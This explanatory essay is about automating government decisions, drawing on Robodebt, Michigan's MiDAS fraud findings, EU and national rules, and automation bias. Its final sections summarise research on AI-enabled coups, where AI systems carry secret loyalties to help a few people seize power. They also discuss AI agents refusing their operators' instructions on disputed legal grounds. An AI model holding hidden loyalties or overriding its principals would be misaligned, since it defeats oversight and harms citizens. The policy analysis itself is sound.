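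Critics of the protections argue that they leave taxpayers paying for posts nobody needs. The Manhattan Institute contends that AI saves the most when it takes over routine duties, which New York forbids, and that cautious managers will avoid even uses that may be legal. It relies mainly on productivity studies from elsewhere and does not estimate how many unneeded posts New York has kept. It also found no formal disputes under the act, though complaints often stay private until someone decides them.

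The cost depends heavily on how jobs are protected. Suppose software leaves an office of 1,000 clerks with 200 more than it needs, each paid the British median of £28,020, and 7% of the staff leave every year. If the office guarantees everyone's job but doesn't replace those who leave, the surplus falls to 130 after one year, 65 after two and almost none after three. The office pays £8.3 million in total for about 300 person-years of unneeded work. If a law instead stops the software from taking over the clerks' duties, the office has to keep all 1,000 positions filled and forgoes £5.6 million a year in salary savings for as long as the law lasts.

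The temporary guarantee compares well with paying people to leave. Current British exit schemes average £63,000 per departure, so 200 departures would cost £12.6 million, although payments to junior staff are probably lower. Surplus clerks can also work on a backlog or check the software's decisions, which reduces the net cost of keeping them. The guarantee is fairly cheap if turnover is steady, but much more expensive if few people leave.

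The case for protecting tasks is stronger while the software is unproven. If a similar rule had stopped Canada from transferring its pay advisers' work in 2016, the country might have avoided much of the damage. But a rule that allows the transfer only once the software is shown to work would prevent such failures at lower cost than one that forbids it even after a successful trial.

New York's legislators must decide by July 2028 whether to renew the protections. A state audit in April 2025 found that New York had no functioning inventory of its AI systems. The state has since published one, but it lists only the systems that agencies use. To estimate what the law has cost, legislators would also need to know which duties agencies would have automated without it.

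## Who answers for decisions when officials are removed from them

Laws like New York's protect staff, but the public also has an interest in whether an official handles a case. An official can call an employer when the figures look odd, warn a manager that a rule is producing absurd results, or refuse an order that breaks the law. A court can ask her to explain what she did. An agency that gives her cases to software has to assign these responsibilities to someone else, and it may not know she had them.

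### From the counter to the system designers

The best-known account of where an official's discretion goes is *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), which traces two Dutch services through several decades of computerisation.

At first, officials awarded student grants largely as they saw fit. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, initially to store records and print decisions. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 law set out the assessment in such detail that clerks only typed in the forms, and a person considered a case only if the student objected. Later, students entered their own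 data, and the typists' jobs began to disappear too.

Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each consider why someone had been speeding. Cameras and a central computer then took over most cases, with a fixed fine for each excess speed. Drivers had been able to get a fine reduced by proving that a road sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this.

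Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion had moved to the system designers, policy lawyers and IT specialists who turned the law into a program. Statutes contain vague terms, which a programmer has to make precise. The designers of the grant system, for example, translated the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. Their mistake could affect more cases than a misreading by one grant officer, who would have got only her own cases wrong.

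The two scholars thought the new systems treated people more equally, and worried more about rigidity and about who supervised the designers. They proposed that parliament review how an agency would program a new law, that people with unusual circumstances be able to ask for an official, and that agencies publish their decision trees. They also pointed out that an agency using income data from the tax authority must make sure both define income the same way, which Australia's benefits agency failed to do.

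### The calculation behind Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The tax office had only the totals employers reported, often for a whole year. Unless the person supplied better figures, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as her actual income.

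Suppose a woman is out of work from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and receives $560 a fortnight in benefit. From January to June she earns $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. In a simplified version of the rules, benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 in a fortnight. She earned nothing while on benefit, so she was entitled to all of it. But her employer reports $26,000 for the tax year without saying when she started, and the software calculates:

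average income = $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

overpayment = 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425 a fortnight

debt = 13 × $425 = $5,525

With the 10% penalty that the scheme often added, the government demands $6,077.50 from someone who owes nothing.

If the employer had reported the correct dates, the software would have spread the $26,000 over January to June and found no debt. But correct dates don't help when earnings vary within the period. Deanna Amato worked for one employer all year but went from full-time to casual work when she began studying. Her lawyers, Browne and Brumby-Rendell (2020), report in *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* that averaging overstated her income almost fourfold for the six fortnights in question and produced a debt of $3,215.38. When the agency finally obtained her payslips, it found an overpayment of $1.48. A later information request showed that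 it had underpaid her by about $480.

Averaging could also work in a person's favour by understating her income in the fortnights when she earned most. The errors did not reliably cancel out for individuals, least of all for casual workers, who made up much of the scheme's target group.

### The checks that disappeared

Centrelink had compared benefit records with tax data for years. According to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), it found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. For 2016–17 it planned about 783,000 interventions, 39 times as many, which it could do cheaply because it dropped most of the investigation.

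| Step | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | Staff investigated the highest risks | Nearly every discrepancy led to a letter |
| Checking the file | A compliance officer looked for an explanation | Software compared the totals |
| Contacting the person | The officer asked about the discrepancy | A letter sent the person to a website |
| Finding actual earnings | The officer could require the employer to provide them | The person had to find old payslips |
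| If nobody replied | The officer went to the employer or bank | Software averaged the annual figure |

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses, reported on the scheme in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces much of its overview. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the planners could have expected averaging to decide most cases. By late January 2017 it had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

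The old compliance officers therefore established what the person had earned as well as doing the arithmetic. Software does the arithmetic better, so an exposure study that rated "calculating overpayments" as highly automatable would have been right about that task, but it would have left out the telephone call to the employer.

Keeping staff would not have been enough, though, because an official instructed to use averaging is no safer than a program that uses it. From July 2015, before the software was ready, the agency had people apply the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. Browne and Brumby-Rendell add that many people who later obtained an internal review found that the reviewer had used averaging again.

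### Warnings inside the departments

The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* lists some of the officials who saw the problem before the scheme began. At the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, an assistant director objected in 2014 that nobody had tested the idea with policy or legal experts. Her director agreed but felt pressed for time. At the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, David Mason wrote in November 2014 that the method was "flawed" because the law required income to be assessed fortnightly. The department's lawyers raised the same concern.

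The warning reached ministers in February 2015, in a paper that noted the plan would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary.

A second chance to stop the scheme came in early 2017, when newspapers were widely reporting false debts and the Ombudsman, Glenn, began to investigate. Social Services gave him a new legal opinion in favour of averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion with the untrue explanation that the scheme had changed since then. Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department at the time. The arithmetic was correct, but the department had stopped collecting the information that would have shown the debts to be wrong.

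The scheme ran for more than two years after that. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaging did not comply with the law, and in November the government conceded Amato's case. It later cancelled all debts based on averaging and repaid the money. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Services Australia, the agency that now pays the benefits, reports that the government accepted all 56 of the inquiry's recommendations, some only in principle.

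Deciding who would answer for it took longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's new National Anti-Corruption Commission. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the commission's report, found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including the former minister Scott Morrison, of corrupt conduct. The anti-corruption commission did not refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court.

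Both findings concern what officials told other officials, not the choice of a formula that produced false debts. That choice in itself may be bad administration without being corrupt. Investigators could establish who knew what because people had put their objections in emails in 2014. If software had drafted the proposal from a minister's instructions, those emails might not have existed.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

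The US state of Michigan automated a more serious accusation, fraud. From October 2013, its MiDAS system screened unemployment benefit claims and sent suspects a questionnaire. According to the appeal ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), the system found fraud if a suspect didn't return the form or ticked certain answers. The penalty could be four times the sum involved. The state stopped issuing these findings automatically in August 2015.

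The error rate usually cited for MiDAS, 93%, comes from a first review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) reported that this review covered about 22,000 findings made by the computer alone, and that a new state law barred fraud findings that no person had verified. The complete figures are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

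| How the state decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Most of the people in the reversed cases had received money they weren't entitled to, but hadn't meant to cheat. The software was much better at finding overpayments than at judging intent, which depends on what someone knew and why they filled in a form the way they did.

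Human review may not explain the gap between 85% and 44%, because the state didn't choose at random which cases went to an investigator, and the ones it referred may have been stronger to begin with. Even if review accounts for the whole gap, investigators still let through thousands of accusations that the state later withdrew.

The state of Michigan, not its officials, paid for the errors. It refunded over $20.8 million, and in January 2024 a court approved another $20 million for the victims (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a federal judge had told officials that they could not defend themselves by saying they were following orders. But in 2023 the appeal court held that the last two supervisors in the case were immune. The four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance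 to appeal before they lost any money, and no earlier ruling had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful.

### Where the law draws the line

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A government can override this right by passing a law that authorises the automation and provides suitable safeguards. Adding an official who approves everything may not be enough to avoid the rule. In its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

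Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed software to issue an official decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. A city could therefore let a program issue parking permits to everyone registered in a street, but not decide whether a bar may open late. Separate provisions for tax and social benefits allow full automation unless something about the case gives an official reason to look at it. A taxpayer can provide such a reason by writing in a box on the tax return. Agencies must also consider relevant facts a person supplies that the program would have ignored.

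Finland was more concerned with who answers for the decision. Its constitution makes officials responsible for the lawfulness of their acts, and a parliamentary committee had objected that it was unclear which official was responsible for an automated decision. Rules in force since May 2023 let an authority automate a case if it needs no individual judgement, or if an official has already made that judgement. The software must follow rules that people wrote in advance, so a machine-learning model can't make the decision. The authority must document those rules and formally approve the system before using it, and people can generally challenge the result for free.

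The EU's AI Act takes a different approach by regulating human oversight. It classes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027.

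Averaging and the logic trees in MiDAS were both fixed rules. Both would pass a test that required only that people write the rules in advance, and the AI Act probably wouldn't cover them, since it excludes software that only carries out rules set by people. A ban on machine learning in decisions therefore prevents a different kind of failure from the two best-known ones.

Requiring a legal basis and documentation would have been more useful in Australia. A department that has to ask parliament for permission to automate, or publish the rule it will apply, finds it harder to leave averaging out of the description. But Australian law already required officials to use fortnightly income, and they broke it for four years, until someone with a lawyer took them to court. In an earlier test case, the government had tried to avoid a ruling by reducing the claimant's debt to zero.

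### Whether a reviewer catches the errors

Many of these laws assume that a person who checks a decision will notice when it is wrong, but experiments give reason to doubt this. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students who had it were far more likely to miss the problem than students who did not. Some also followed the aid's advice when their instruments showed that it was wrong.

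*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This suggests that they didn't defer to advice just because it came from a computer, but it doesn't show that they could tell good advice from bad. Officials in the last experiment may also have been unusually wary, because it took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, partly with the help of an algorithm, had falsely accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud.

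An older Dutch study of real casework, cited by Bovens and Zouridis, found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software supported officials fully. Most of the errors arose where the software covered only part of the problem, because officials relied on it for the rest as well. This raises doubts about agencies' plans to have AI draft decisions for officials to approve.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. He warned that a nominal reviewer can make things worse, because a poor system then seems safe and someone junior can be blamed.

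Reviewers also introduce mistakes. Suppose software decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 2,000 wrong. An official spends five minutes on each and catches half of the errors, but she also wrongly overturns 1% of the 98,000 correct decisions:

errors after review = 1,000 missed + 980 new = 1,980

The office has spent about 8,300 hours, the equivalent of five full-time posts, to remove 20 errors. If the reviewer wrongly overturned only one correct decision in a thousand, the total number of errors would fall to 1,098, and the posts might be well worth their cost.

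An agency can measure both rates by slipping cases with known answers into the reviewer's queue. It can also give her fewer cases and more information about each. The compliance officers in Australia had been useful because they collected facts the software did not have. A reviewer who sees only the software's summary has little chance of finding what it left out. The Swedish auditors' complaint about unchecked parental benefit showed that it also matters to select some cases at random, because a reviewer who sees only flagged cases never learns what the software wrongly let pass.

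### Officials who refuse

A larger argument for keeping people in government offices is that a ruler who wants to break the law needs many people to carry out the orders, and each can refuse, delay or tell a journalist. In September 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax agency, a list of some 200 supporters of the president's opponent to investigate. Walters, with the backing of the Treasury secretary, locked the list in a safe and did not act on it.

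Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this restraint. They worry mainly that a small group could seize a state by using AI to do the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse. They describe systems that a leader openly makes loyal to himself, systems with built-in secret loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the most capable models.

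An illegal order is less likely to be exposed when fewer people know about it. If the order needs 100 officials, and each independently has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does so is 87% (1 − 0.98^100). If AI agents do most of the work and only three people need to know, the chance falls to 6%. Real officials do not act independently, since fear or loyalty can silence a whole office at once, so 87% is too high for a frightened civil service. Exposure would still become less likely as fewer officials were involved.

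Robodebt is a reason not to rely too heavily on officials to stop unlawful schemes. Thousands of people worked in the two departments and several had identified the flaw in writing, yet the scheme ran for four years. No one gave a plainly criminal order, officials could point to a legal opinion, and each could believe that someone more senior had settled the question. Most illegality in administration happens this way. Officials are probably more likely to refuse when an order is flagrantly unlawful, as it was in 1972.

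Officials also use their freedom badly. Under the old Dutch grant system, a head of department could decide that a student who arrived by car didn't need the money. In 2015 Kim Davis, an elected county clerk in Kentucky, refused on grounds of conscience to issue marriage licences after the US Supreme Court had ruled that same-sex couples could marry. The couples had a legal right to the licences, which a program would have issued, and a judge jailed Davis for contempt. Officials who can obstruct unlawful orders can also obstruct lawful ones, and an elected government has a fair complaint if its staff block policies they merely dislike.

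Software is also easier to inspect in some respects. An auditor can run the same claim through a system a thousand times, changing only the applicant's name or sex, which nobody can do with a grant officer. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents, especially those working for governments, be designed to refuse illegal instructions. If that worked, every agent in an agency would refuse a ruler's illegal order, instead of one brave official in fifty.

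Whether an AI agent would refuse an unlawful instruction would depend on who controls it. An employer cannot edit an official's conscience, but whoever runs an AI system can usually change its instructions or replace the model. Auditors help only if the government has to let them in, and the code for Trelleborg's benefit software became public only after a court ruling. The law may also be disputed. In 2017 an agent at Social Services would have found one departmental opinion that averaging was allowed and another, from 2014, that doubted it. To refuse, the agent would have had to follow the 2014 opinion against the wishes of the people it worked for.

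Some jobs also provide more of this restraint than others. A clerk who renews driving licences has few chances to stop an abuse of power, so a state loses little protection by automating her job. It loses more by automating decisions about whom to audit, whose benefit to stop or whose debt to collect from wages. Davidson and colleagues want rules that bar AI systems from helping anyone seize power, and checks that prevent a few people from controlling those systems. For a tax or benefits agency, that could mean requiring several officials to approve any change to who gets investigated, and sending a record of each change to an auditor whom the minister can't dismiss. This would take far fewer people than the agency employs now, but they would need secure jobs and enough knowledge of the casework to recognise an order they ought to refuse.
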